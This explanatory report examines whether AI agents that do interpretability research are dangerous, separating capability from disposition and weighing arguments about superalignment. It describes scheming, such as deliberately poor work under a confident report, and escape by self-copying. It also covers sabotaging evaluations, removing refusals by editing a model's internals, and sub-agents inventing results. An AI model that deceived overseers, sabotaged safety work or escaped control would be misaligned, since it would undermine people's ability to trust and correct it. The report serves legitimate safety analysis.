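# Dangerous capability and dangerous disposition in AI systems that do interpretability research

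## What is an AI interpretability researcher, and what do capability and disposition mean?

Interpretability is research that explains what a neural network does by studying its internal computations. Engineers choose how a network learns without specifying what it learns, and the result is a very large set of numbers that nobody can read the way a programmer reads source code. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses "interpretability" more broadly for any effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do, and calls the study of internal mechanisms "mechanistic interpretability". This report uses "interpretability" in the narrower sense.

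An AI interpretability researcher, or interpretability agent, is an AI system that plans and runs interpretability experiments and reports findings, with little or no human direction. Researchers build these agents partly because the work is slow by hand and models keep growing. Many people in the field also hope that examining the insides of an AI system will reveal safety problems that its behaviour does not show, such as hidden goals, and an agent could examine far more than people can. Some writers argue that any AI good enough for the job would itself already be dangerous. Judging that claim requires knowing what these agents do, how well they do it, and how a system's capabilities (what it can do) differ from its dispositions (what it tends to do).

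### A small example of interpretability

A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes that list through a series of layers to predict the next word. Each number usually helps represent many unrelated things, so researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the list as a much longer list of "features", almost all of which are zero for any given text. Ideally, each feature stands for something a person can recognise.

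In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) describe a feature of this kind in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. They read it as a marker of Spanish or Hispanic language and culture. This was at first only a guess from correlation, so they tested it by giving the model the opening "Hello, my name is". The unmodified model wrote about a Michael who studies at the University of Iowa. When they turned the feature up strongly, it wrote about a Carlos who was going to study at the University of Costa Rica. The chat version of the model switched from Italy to "España" when they asked it for a holiday destination.

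So the feature affects the output roughly as the guess predicts. But turning a feature up very high shows only that it can change the output, not that the model normally relies on it. To test that, researchers turn the feature down and see what the model stops doing. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando did this elsewhere in the same work, with an internal direction that distinguished prompts about explosives from harmless ones. When they suppressed it, the model's refusal of a dangerous request weakened, but it still answered ordinary requests and still refused an unrelated illicit one. They withheld the details needed to reproduce the result.

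### What an interpretability agent does, step by step

In 2024, Shaham and colleagues built MAIA, an agent that studied single neurons in vision models by making and editing test images. Most automated work on language models was simpler. A language model read the texts that most strongly activated a feature and wrote a one-line description in a single pass, without testing it. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando wanted to test the descriptions too, so they built InterpAgent, which consists of a supervising language model and two sub-agents, one that finds features and one that explains them.

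A run begins with a request in plain English, for example for features related to Spanish. The finder needs a set of prompts that someone has already sorted into groups. It runs them all through the model under study and records how strongly each feature responds to each prompt. For each feature, it then uses a standard statistical test to check whether responses are stronger inside the group than outside it. It corrects for the false positives that thousands of tests will produce and discards features whose difference is real but tiny. A language model then screens the remaining features. It kept six of 3,394 candidates for the Semitic languages and thirty of 753 for the Germanic languages.

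The explainer takes one surviving feature and a first hypothesis about it. It writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature if the hypothesis is right and 12 closely matched prompts that should not, runs both sets, and scores the hypothesis on seven measures. One of these is Cohen's *d*:

*d* = (mean activation on the predicted positives − mean activation on the controls) ÷ pooled standard deviation

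A *d* near zero means that the hypothesis does not help predict when the feature responds, and values above 0.8 are conventionally considered large. For another measure, a language model is given only the wording of the hypothesis and sorts examples by whether they activated the feature. The agent then checks its worst scores for signs of what is wrong (poor sorting suggests that the description is too broad) and revises the hypothesis. It stops after a fixed number of rounds, or earlier if the same hypothesis keeps ranking first and fresh controls produce no new counterexamples. The output is a written explanation with a log of every hypothesis and test. If two quite different explanations do about equally well, the agent reports both and flags the feature as having more than one meaning.

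One of the loop's best results involved a feature that the one-shot method had described as responding to expressions of knowledge and understanding about technology and troubleshooting. The agent noticed that the texts were in informal French, and its best revised description scored a *d* of 2.53, against 0.00 for the original. But a third revision in nearly the same words scored −0.72, so the score seems to depend a good deal on which two dozen prompts the agent happens to write.

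Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's headline results are, on their own, weak evidence that revised hypotheses are better than one-shot descriptions. They report that a revised hypothesis beat the one-shot description for 64% of features when GPT-4o mini ran the loop, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But up to four revisions competed against each original, and picking at random among five candidates would put a revision first 80% of the time.

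A comparison with human findings is more persuasive. Researchers had earlier spent about a day identifying by hand four neurons that handle closing quotation marks in a small Python-writing model. InterpAgent found two of the four in under two minutes, though its designers had helped by supplying prompts already grouped by type of quotation mark. The work is also cheap, at about $6 per thousand features with GPT-4o mini.

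### How good such agents are in 2026

Explaining a circuit, a set of components inside a model that together carry out some task, is harder than explaining one feature. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested agents on 84 small circuits with 163 components in total. Such explanations are usually hard to score because nobody knows the right answer for sure. Khan and colleagues avoided this problem by using models that other researchers had derived from short programs, so that the program gives the true role of every component. One of the models, for instance, takes a string of letters and outputs at each position the fraction of letters so far that were "x". It has one component that detects an "x" and another that averages over the positions so far.

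Their agent, HyVE, receives the circuit and a few example inputs and outputs. For each component, it observes the activations, proposes a role, and designs an intervention that could refute the proposal. After three attempts, it assigns the component to one of five broad types and describes its role in words. It also describes what the whole circuit computes. Khan and colleagues ran HyVE with four language models.

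| Language model | Right type of component | Quality of description (0–1) | Right account of the whole task | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The scores in the first column make the agents look somewhat better than they are, because 72 of the 163 components belong to one type, so an agent that always named that type would score 44%. The circuits are also tiny, averaging about two components. Still, the free descriptions are fairly useful, with a quality score near 0.6 based on the lower of two judges' marks.

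On a subset that people marked by hand, the three stronger models nearly always drew their hypotheses from what they had observed. They did worse at designing experiments that would show whether a hypothesis was false and at writing code to run those experiments. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest experiments but failed to execute about half its code. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, without HyVE's fixed procedure. It identified the overall task exactly as often as HyVE did, but it intervened on the model in only 15 of the 31 cases. In four cases it never loaded the model and guessed the task from the examples. A reader could not have told from the final answers alone which ones rested on an experiment.

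Scores varied more on a real model. In a ten-component circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight components correctly and two partly, while GPT-5.4 described six correctly and three partly. Gemini 3.1 Pro had been the best of the four at naming the whole task on the small circuits, but here it got one component right and seven wrong, often because it treated a signal that only correlated with the answer as a cause of it.

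In all these tests, somebody else had chosen what to explain. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents much more freedom. It used the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so that an agent could not look up the findings. The researchers who wrote each paper then graded the agent's attempt as they would a conference submission. One question was whether a language model's "persona" can be split into separate traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. The other was how to design an alarm that goes off when a certain kind of model for tables of data starts to lose accuracy, given full access to that model's internal activations. Neither is a standard interpretability task, though both involve working with a model's internals.

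Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model usage, additional money for computing, its own virtual machine and access to the open web. The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People had to resolve only one technical problem, a bug in the software that ran the agent. This surprised the team, because nine of the eleven colleagues who answered a survey question about it beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve.

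The authors still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early ones, but faulted the work that followed. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried six approaches on weak tests, dropped all of them within fourteen hours, and wrote a paper arguing that no approach of the kind could work. Its reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Both agents repeatedly submitted drafts to their own automated reviewer, which never recommended acceptance. They responded by adding caveats to their existing claims and never started over, and both stopped with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. A rerun of the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in much the same ways, except that it used up the money in about two days.

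Two questions are very few, the graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and Kirgis and colleagues point out that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Still, the papers were bad enough that bias probably does not explain the verdicts. The verdicts may not hold for newer models, some of which the team plans to test. The same weakness appeared in both studies, although they used different tasks and models. The agents form a sensible guess and write most of the code, but they are much less good at finding out whether the guess is wrong and changing course when it is.

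### Capability, disposition and opportunity

The parts of those results about engineering, experiments and judgement concern capability, which is what a system can do under favourable conditions when it tries or is made to try. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes capability tests as tests of what AI systems can and cannot do, and says evaluators should record, among other things, the tools, settings and budget the system had. These conditions affect how well a system performs. When Kirgis and colleagues first ran their agents with the models' extended reasoning switched off, the literature reviews and the writing were much worse. A failure therefore proves less than a success, because the system may lack the ability or the testers might not have found the way to bring it out.

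A disposition, which many papers call a "propensity", is what a system tends to do in given circumstances. The difference between capability and disposition is clearest with deception, which Carro and colleagues list among the capabilities that evaluators test. A system may deceive very skilfully when a tester instructs it to, but tell the truth in everyday use. A high score on the test is then evidence of its capability but very little evidence of its disposition.

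Kirgis and colleagues also found some evidence about disposition. They read the logs for signs that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data to make a paper look better, and found none. The agents had started with more marketable claims and dropped them when the results went the other way. Subordinate agents did invent or misstate results five times, but the main agent caught each instance. So these were weak researchers that reported their failures fairly honestly when they knew that someone was evaluating them. It is unclear how far these observations apply in other circumstances.

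Opportunity is the access, tools and lack of checks that let a system use a capability. HyVE ran its code in a sealed-off process with one small model loaded. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had the open web, an email account and rented computers, and in one run the agent left an access token in its code repository. The same language model would have the same capabilities and dispositions in either setting, but how much harm it could do would be very different.

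A system is misaligned if it has goals or tendencies that conflict with what its developers and users intend. The term is broad and can be hard to apply. The agents in the NeurIPS experiment ignored explicit limits on the length of their papers and rules about how long to explore. Kirgis and colleagues attribute this to instructions fading from the agent's working memory over a run of several days, which would make it a shortcoming of capability. Someone who saw only the overlong papers could not tell whether the agents had lost track of their instructions or had a settled tendency to disregard them.

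Scheming is narrower than misalignment. A system schemes if it hides misaligned goals from people while working towards them. An agent that openly declines to study a certain model may be misaligned, but it is not scheming. An agent that agrees, deliberately does the work badly and writes a confident report is scheming if it does so to serve a goal it conceals. Scheming takes capability, since a system has to keep its deception consistent, and that is one reason people confuse the two. None of the agents described above showed any sign of scheming.

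### The locksmith

Most people already distinguish well between capability and disposition in daily life. A good locksmith can open any door in the street, so she has the capability a burglar needs. Her van full of tools and list of customers' addresses also give her plenty of opportunity. Her customers don't conclude that she burgles, because they know that skill with locks doesn't imply a habit of stealing. If they worry at all, they ask about her record rather than her skill.

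The comparison fails because customers' confidence in locksmiths comes from long experience. Over centuries, people have learned roughly how often a locksmith turns out to be a thief, what tempts locksmiths to steal, and what happens to those who get caught, and a new locksmith is a human being much like the earlier ones. Experience with interpretability agents amounts to a few years and a small number of careful studies, the most open-ended of which rests on five runs, including the pilots. It also goes out of date quickly, because each new model goes through a new round of training and may not share the dispositions of the last. The locksmith example therefore shows that great skill does not by itself imply bad conduct, but it gives no reason to assume good conduct in a system about which nobody has comparable knowledge.

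### Assistants and self-directed researchers

"Interpretability agent" covers systems with very different amounts of freedom. InterpAgent has little. Its designers instruct the supervising model to "NEVER create or invent new tasks on your own", and a person supplies both the request and the sorted prompts. HyVE chooses its own hypotheses and experiments but is given a circuit that has already been found. Khan and colleagues conclude that such agents are, for now, useful in practice as assistants to human researchers, who should be able to see the failed and unfinished experiments as well as the successful ones. The agents in the NeurIPS experiment had more freedom. They decided which data to use, what would count as evidence and which findings to write up, though people still supplied the question. Interest in more autonomous work is growing, and *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark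 for autonomous research with sparse autoencoders.

A system that sets its own research questions would be at the far end, and the claim that a capable interpreter is already dangerous is mainly about such systems. With an assistant, a person who knows why a feature is of interest looks at each result and has a fair chance of noticing a slanted or careless one. A self-directed researcher decides which models to examine, which suspicions to follow up and when to stop looking. If it never investigates some part of a model, there is no faulty experiment for anyone to find. Its dispositions then affect what people believe about other AI systems, even if every result it reports is correct.

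## What does it mean to say that a capable interpreter is already dangerous?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the argument behind this claim in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit known for its warnings about advanced AI, and Soares is its president. The book is mainly about superintelligence, AI that surpasses every human at almost every mental task. Yudkowsky and Soares think that if anyone builds it with anything like current methods, it will kill everyone, and they want an international treaty to stop the research that could lead to it.

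AI companies have a different plan, often called "superalignment". They hope AI will do much of the work of solving the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system's goals match what people intend. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this plan in chapter 11. The book's online page for that chapter, *An Alchemy, Not a Science*, lists the chapter's questions, including where interpretability fits in and whether people can just direct AI to solve the problem for them.

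### Weak and strong superalignment

Yudkowsky and Soares answer those two questions differently, because they distinguish two versions of the plan. In weak superalignment, AI only helps people understand whether another AI is aligned. In strong superalignment, AI does all the alignment work.

They accept part of the weak version, agreeing that a "relatively unintelligent AI" could help with interpretability. But they object that people could learn to read some of an AI's mind and still not know how to align it, just as they could learn what happens inside atoms and still not know how to build a reactor that won't melt down. This objection is about how little the work would achieve, and it doesn't imply that the AI doing the work would be dangerous.

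The danger arises with the strong version. They write that an AI able to carry it out would be "too smart, too dangerous, and would not be trustworthy". They think that an AI of human ability couldn't solve the alignment problem, and would admit this if it were honest. In their view, solving it would take an AI smarter than humanity's geniuses, and people "can't trust an AI like that, before you've solved the alignment problem". In the book's online supplement, they add that an AI this capable could also plan strategically and deceive, so researchers would struggle to tell an honest solution from a trap.

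This passage therefore shows that a capable interpreter is dangerous only if serious interpretability takes about as much ability as solving alignment. That premise looks false for today's assistants. InterpAgent tested explanations of features with GPT-4o mini, which is not more capable than humanity's geniuses. The premise is more plausible for a self-directed researcher that decides which parts of a large model to examine and when it has understood them. But human researchers of ordinary talent already do this kind of work, and an agent that matched them could do a great deal of it just by running in many copies. A thousand copies of a good researcher might together outdo any genius. They would also have more opportunity to do harm than a single copy, but the copying would not give any of them a new goal.

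### Is there a "sweet spot"?

Some people who share Yudkowsky and Soares's view have tried to close this gap by arguing that no AI will be smart enough to solve alignment and yet too weak to rebel. They consider an AI that beats the best human experts at AI research, safety research and philosophy. If it ran as fast as current models and in as many copies, they point out, it might already be able to take over the world. They also argue that its instructions will conflict in places, so it must be good at reconciling competing aims. If such an AI spends the equivalent of years thinking about the motives of AI systems, it will probably think about its own motives too and notice where they differ from what people want. And even if there were a safe range of ability, they argue, it would be small, and companies racing each other would pass through it without stopping.

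*Why I don't believe Superalignment will work* argues that strong alignment abilities would have to arrive long before AI became dangerous enough to threaten human survival. Sudden progress would leave little time for this. The essay gives the example of Go, where programs trained by playing against themselves passed human level within hours or days. A new algorithm might take AI to a superhuman level in a single training run, leaving no period in which a weaker AI could help.

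These arguments make a reasonable case that an AI able to solve the whole alignment problem would have very dangerous abilities. They are weaker on motives, because an AI can only notice that its aims differ from people's if they do differ. Defenders sometimes reply that the aims must differ, because developers who knew how to build a powerful AI with good goals wouldn't need it to solve alignment for them. But an AI may have good goals even if its developers can't guarantee them, just as an employer with no reliable way to screen for honesty may still have honest staff. It may also be much easier to align an AI that is only just able to take over safety research than one vastly smarter than people, so developers could succeed at the easier task without having solved the harder one.

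The arguments also set a very high bar, since an AI could find out something useful about another model without coming close to solving alignment. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book, grants that AI systems may not make large, trustworthy contributions until they are highly intelligent and dangerous. But he finds it hard to rule out near-future systems that are capable enough to produce useful insights and aligned enough not to kill anyone. The case for interpretability agents requires little more than this modest claim.

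### Four meanings of "dangerous"

In these arguments, "dangerous" can mean at least four things. Each depends on different premises and has different consequences for anyone thinking of using an interpretability agent.

Calling a capable interpreter dangerous can mean that the agent could do great harm if it tried. This is true only if skill at interpretability comes with harmful abilities, such as deceiving people or breaking into computers, and the agent has enough access to use them. The locksmith is dangerous in this sense too, and people still hire her. A laboratory could likewise use the agent while limiting its access, monitoring its actions, and investigating its goals. The agent's ability to do harm doesn't give the laboratory a reason to disbelieve its results.

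The claim that the agent *would* try to do harm is much stronger. It requires the agent to have a goal that the harm would serve, to keep that goal across situations, and to judge at some point that acting on it is worthwhile. Yudkowsky and Soares support the claim with a general argument that ability brings goals. If the claim is true, people can't take the agent's reports at face value, because misleading them about another AI may be one of the easiest ways for the agent to get what it wants. The agent might still be useful, though. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, describes two ways to get safe research from advanced AI. Developers can prevent the AI from scheming, or they can find ways to get safe work from AIs that scheme. He considers failure quite plausible but thinks people can do a lot to improve the odds.

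Someone might also call the agent dangerous because *nobody can yet tell* whether it would attack. This is mostly a claim about people's knowledge, and it holds if the available methods can't establish an AI's goals well enough and the stakes are high enough for the uncertainty to matter. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the methods are inadequate because any test people could survive an AI failing takes place under different conditions from those in which it could kill everyone, so good results may not carry over. On this view, people should hold back from relying on the agent, or keep it under tight checks, until they know more. Better evidence could remove this objection without any change to the agent, whereas an agent that really would attack has to be retrained or contained.

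Finally, *people* could misuse the agent or steal it. This requires someone hostile who can get access to the agent and has a use for its abilities. The agent's own goals matter much less here. A perfectly obedient agent may even be worse, since it would also obey a thief. The remedies are to secure the model's weights, restrict who can use it and monitor what they ask for. A stolen copy could do a lot of damage, but the theft wouldn't make the original's findings less reliable.

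An agent can also be untrustworthy without being dangerous in any of these ways, because it gets things wrong. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) lists several ways this could happen. AI agents may make "alien mistakes", which don't resemble human ones and which reviewers may therefore miss even when they would be easy to correct. Agents that share weights, training and data also tend to make the same mistakes. If three reviewers each miss a certain flaw one time in ten, and their errors are independent, all three will miss it only one time in a thousand. Three copies of one model may all miss it for the same reason, and then the chance stays close to one in ten. Calling an agent "untrustworthy" can therefore mean either that it would deceive people or that it would mislead them by mistake, and good goals would prevent only the deception.

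### Where the inference goes wrong

Some versions of the argument use "dangerous" in two of these senses. Someone establishes that a strong interpreter has dangerous abilities, adds that nobody should rely on a dangerous AI, and concludes that nobody should rely on the interpreter. In the first step, "dangerous" means that the AI could do harm, but the second step sounds obvious only if the word means that the AI is likely to do harm.

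Writing the risk as a product makes the mistake easier to see. Take one particular harm, for example that the agent copies itself to computers outside the laboratory's control. The chance that the agent deliberately does this and succeeds is

P(harm) = P(can) × P(would, given can) × P(is not stopped, given both)

This is the ordinary rule for the probability that several things are all true, and it holds even if the factors influence one another. It leaves out theft and honest mistakes, which need separate estimates.

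Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers see a 90% chance that an agent could escape, a 2% chance that it would try if it could, and a 50% chance that nothing would stop it if it tried. The risk of escape is then 0.9 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.009, or 0.9%. Someone who hears that the agent is "dangerous" and pictures it trying to escape has implicitly raised the 2% to 100%. The risk becomes 0.9 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.45, or 45%, which is fifty times higher without any new evidence about the agent's goals.

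But ability also matters. Suppose a weaker agent has a 10% chance of being able to escape, the same 2% chance of trying, and a 10% chance of getting past the laboratory's checks. The risk from this agent is 0.02%. The stronger agent is 45 times as risky with the same disposition, because it is more likely to be able to escape and harder to stop. So people who worry about very capable interpreters are right that capability raises the risk, but they need a further argument to show that the risk is high.

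The three factors also have to be about the same harm, which is easy to forget because "misaligned" is such a broad word. The philosopher Will MacAskill has accused Yudkowsky and Soares of sliding between two meanings of it. In the mild sense, a misaligned AI doesn't always try to do what its developers or users intended. In the strong sense, it tries hard to disempower humanity whenever it has the chance. The agents in the NeurIPS experiment that ignored limits on the length of their papers might count as misaligned in the mild sense. If an agent ignored such limits in one task out of five, it would be wrong to put 20% into the formula as the chance that it would try to escape, because escaping is a very different act from exceeding a page limit.

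The 2% is also ambiguous. It could be the chance that the agent tries to escape on any given run, independent of the other runs. If people shut it down after its first failed attempt, the chance that it escapes at some point in a hundred runs is then 0.9 × (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), or about 78%. Or the 2% could be the researchers' degree of belief that training has left the model with a hidden goal that it would act on whenever it could. In that case, with the same shutdown rule, the risk can't exceed 0.9 × 0.02, or 1.8%, however many times they run it. The second reading seems closer to what people fear from scheming. It also implies that if the model has such a goal, every copy of it probably does too.

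### Do Yudkowsky and Soares confuse capability with disposition?

The passage about strong superalignment probably doesn't use "too dangerous" and "would not be trustworthy" to mean the same thing, since it lists them as separate problems. It also says that people can't trust such an AI *before* solving the alignment problem, which suggests that the concern is what people will know at the time. On this interpretation, the argument doesn't have to show that the AI would attack. It is enough that nobody could establish that it wouldn't, and that being wrong would be fatal.

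"Would not be trustworthy" could refer to a known bad character or to an unknown one, since people distrust known liars but may also decline to trust a stranger. Elsewhere, Yudkowsky and Soares clearly believe that a superintelligence built with current methods would pursue strange purposes of its own and see little use in keeping humans around. But they argue for this belief rather than assuming it through the word "dangerous". A reader who finds those arguments unconvincing still has to address the more cautious point that nobody knows what the system would be like. The charge of conflating capability with disposition is fairer against short versions of the argument that only list what a strong interpreter could do.

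The case for caution is quite strong when the possible harm is extreme. Correcting the mistake in the example lowers the estimate from 45% to 0.9%, but hardly anyone would accept a 0.9% chance of human extinction in exchange for some research on neural networks. As Kraus says, uncertainty means the risk could be higher or lower than estimated, and even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high. With P(can) fixed at 0.9, the table shows how low the probability that the agent would try must be to keep the total risk within a chosen limit.

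| Highest acceptable risk | Highest P(would) if checks fail half the time | Highest P(would) if checks fail 1 time in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.22% | 11% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0022% | 0.11% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00022% | 0.011% |

With poor checks and a strict limit, researchers would need to be almost certain of the agent's good intentions, and it's hard to see what test could make them that sure. Better checks help a lot. An 11% chance that the agent would try is alarming, but it would still keep the total risk at 1 in 1,000 if the checks worked 99 times out of 100. Kraus's examples of such checks include cheap, fast language models that continuously review an AI's memory, outputs and emails for signs of malice. But how well the checks work depends on how capable the agent is, and nobody can measure how often they would fail against an agent more capable than any that people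 have tested.

An unverified disposition can be a good enough reason not to rely on a very capable agent. This conclusion is about how much evidence people should demand, and it doesn't show that the agent has bad goals or that its findings are false. The same objection applies outside interpretability, for example to an equally capable agent that writes accounting software and has the same access and the same unexamined goals.

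The objection is useful only if some evidence could answer it. If nothing learned from weaker AIs counts, because those AIs couldn't have killed everyone, then the objection amounts to a permanent ban on AIs that could. Kraus asks why Yudkowsky and Soares expect such a sharp divide between the AIs that people can safely study and the first ones that are too powerful to recover from. If ability grows gradually, people should be able to learn a fair amount about each generation from the one before it, and each generation could help check the next. Small risks would still add up. If each step had a 98% chance of preserving good goals, the chance that they survived ten steps would be about 82%, assuming the first system had good goals.

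Whether it is more cautious to leave the agent unused depends on what people would do without it. Carlsmith argues that making superintelligence safe may take a huge amount of difficult work in very little time, and that human researchers are too slow and too few. Suppose that without the agent, companies would keep building more powerful systems with a 10% chance of catastrophe, and that the agent's findings would cut this to 8%. Adding the agent's own 0.9% risk brings the total to about 8.8%, so using it is safer. But if an international halt could hold the risk at 1%, and the findings would cut it only to 0.8%, using the agent would raise the total to about 1.7%.

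People who agree about the agent can therefore disagree about using it, because they disagree about whether a halt is possible. The essay *alignment bootstrapping is dangerous*, which argues against relying on AI to align later AI, partly blames AI companies for this because they publish alignment plans without admitting that the plans are frighteningly risky or that they would prefer a coordinated slowdown. Their silence makes a slowdown harder to arrange, and cautious developers then feel forced to follow a dangerous plan because it seems the least bad one available.

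## Which dangerous abilities come with skill at interpretability?

The claim that an AI system skilled at interpretability research *could* do great harm assumes that its skill comes with some harmful ability, such as breaking into computers. Either the research requires that ability, or the system has it only because its builders started from a general-purpose model. A rough test is whether the system's research would get worse without the ability. If it wouldn't, a narrower system could in principle do the same work with less potential for harm.

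### The skills one by one

Open-ended interpretability research needs at least the following skills.

| Skill | Use in interpretability | Use in doing harm |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | Running models, writing and repairing experiments | Direct: a large part of finding and exploiting security flaws |
| Altering a model's internals | Testing what a feature or component does | Direct: disabling a model's refusals |
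| Knowledge of how developers train and test models | Knowing where to look and which results to distrust | Direct: sabotaging safety research, speeding up AI development |
| Experiment design and judgement | Finding out whether a guess is wrong | Only in combination, for example with knowledge of biology |
| Working for days without help | Finishing large studies | Only in combination, for example with hacking |
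| Statistics | Separating real effects from noise | Hardly any |

An agent that writes its own experiments has to read unfamiliar code, guess why it isn't working, change something and run it again. People who look for security flaws do much the same. They also need knowledge that interpretability researchers rarely use, such as how a web browser manages memory, so programming skill alone doesn't make someone a good hacker.

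An agent also needs little programming skill if people write its tools. InterpAgent mostly fills in settings for two ready-made sub-agents. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes another agent, running on the general-purpose model Claude Opus 4.1, that works out what each component of a circuit does. In each round it studies the latest results, writes three to five hypotheses and requests further experiments from a set of standard tools. This takes a lot of reasoning but hardly any software engineering. However, such an agent can run only the kinds of experiment that its designers foresaw, and a self-directed researcher would eventually need other kinds.

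Of the skills in the table, the ability to alter a model's internals is the most specific to interpretability. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando were testing a hypothesis when they suppressed an internal direction and weakened a model's refusal of a dangerous request. Someone with a stolen or openly published model could use the same technique to remove its safeguards. The harm is limited because removing a refusal gives access only to what the model already knows.

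Knowledge of how developers train and test models may matter most, since an agent could misuse it without hacking anything. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the AI blogger Zvi quotes OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2, the company's report on its safety tests, which warns that a model could alter evaluation code or results, produce unsuitable training data, or give researchers misleading accounts of experiments. Each of these actions might look like ordinary work and do no immediate harm, yet weaken the safety measures on later models. An interpretability agent would be well placed to do this because its job is to tell people about other models, and producing a convincing false finding takes much the same knowledge as producing a true one.

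The same knowledge helps people build stronger AI, and at least one developer has restricted its model's help with that. In June 2026, the first version of Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 described new limits on the model's help with developing frontier language models. Anthropic justified the limits by citing the ability of recent models to speed up their own development. The card's examples included training pipelines, the systems that spread training over many machines, and chip design, but not interpretability.

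Experiment design, judgement and stamina do no harm on their own, but they make other abilities more dangerous. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi quotes Anthropic's finding from biology tests that Claude Mythos 5.2 shows "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". The model cites papers that are only loosely relevant and overrates the novelty of small variations on existing work. The agents in the NeurIPS experiment had a related weakness, since they built a great deal on ideas they had barely tested. Better training might fix this in AI research but not in biology. However, the two failures look similar enough that an agent with really good research judgement would probably do better in both fields. If so, progress towards a self-directed interpreter would also remove one of the current limits on AI help with weapons.

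### Abilities the research doesn't need

Explaining how Llama-3-8B adds three numbers doesn't require knowing how to grow a virus. Interpretability agents have dangerous knowledge like this because their builders use general-purpose models, and most of the research would go on unharmed without it. Some safety work needs a little of it. For example, an agent must recognise the topic of nerve agents to report that a feature responds to them, though that takes far less knowledge than making the weapon.

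Whether interpretability research requires an understanding of deception depends on the task. An agent can explain arithmetic circuits without it, but an agent looking for hidden goals has to know how a system might mislead its overseers and what traces this would leave. That knowledge would also help a system mislead its overseers. So research that bears more directly on safety requires more dangerous knowledge.

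Yudkowsky makes a broader version of this point about alignment research. In an interview that Carlsmith quotes, he says an AI doing this work would have to understand AI design, human psychology, game theory, computer security and how AI could go wrong. He would rather have AI work on raising human intelligence through biology, which involves fewer such subjects.

In an appendix to his essay on automating alignment research, Carlsmith agrees that alignment research involves more dangerous subjects than narrower sciences do, and counts this in favour of using AI for the narrower ones. But developers train frontier models on text from across the internet, so the models will have been trained on material about psychology, computer security and alignment whatever job they do. Avoiding this would require very different training. Alignment research makes the models engage with these subjects much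 more, but he thinks the extra risk is worth taking.

This is a good answer to the worry that alignment research *makes* an AI dangerous. It does little to address the worry that the AI is already dangerous, because it accepts that the AI already has the knowledge. Yudkowsky says that even his own alternative, the biology project, would probably kill everyone, so his case depends less on which subjects the AI studies than on its general ability.

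### What developers found in 2026

OpenAI sorts dangerous abilities into levels, with "High" below "Critical". In September 2026 it placed GPT-6 Astra at Critical in cyber security, the first of its models to get there. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model qualifies if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown security flaws and build working attacks on them, at every level of severity, in many well-defended critical systems without human help.
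- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

These abilities have kept growing. On a test with recently published flaws in the Chrome browser and its JavaScript engine, GPT-6 Astra ran code of its own choosing in 31.5% of attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, did so in 53.5%, as Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports. In December the UK's AI Security Institute said that a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra had solved a test that the institute had hoped to use for months. Mynet's *GPT-6.2 Astra'dan 'ürküten' başarı* reports that the test took five months to prepare and the model solved it in five hours. That version lacked the public one's safeguards, so its result is better evidence of what the model can do. In tests by the security firm Irregular, the GPT-6.2 models still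 left the 15 hardest challenges unsolved, and no model got into a fully protected target.

Anthropic reports less severe findings for Claude Opus 5.5. The model's *System Card* (2026), published in September, credits it with "CB-1" capabilities in chemistry and biology but not "CB-2". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Mythos 5.1 explains that a CB-1 model could give meaningful help to someone with a basic technical background who wants to make a known weapon. A CB-2 model could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic also found no sign that Opus 5.5 can develop new kinds of cyber attack, and judged it far from able to replace the company's research scientists.

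Mythos 5.2, released in November, is also below CB-2, though it came closer. On one set of biological tasks, graders estimated that teams without the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce what teams produced with its help. The estimate for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. No report from these exercises has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

Anthropic's judgement about AI research is more open to dispute. In September, its own measures showed no lasting doubling in the pace of development due to AI. Zvi objects to its decision to classify Mythos 5.2 as below the corresponding threshold. He points out that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had just estimated that AI was making research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly as much as 3 times. METR's estimate was for a different internal model, but he considers the two models reasonably close.

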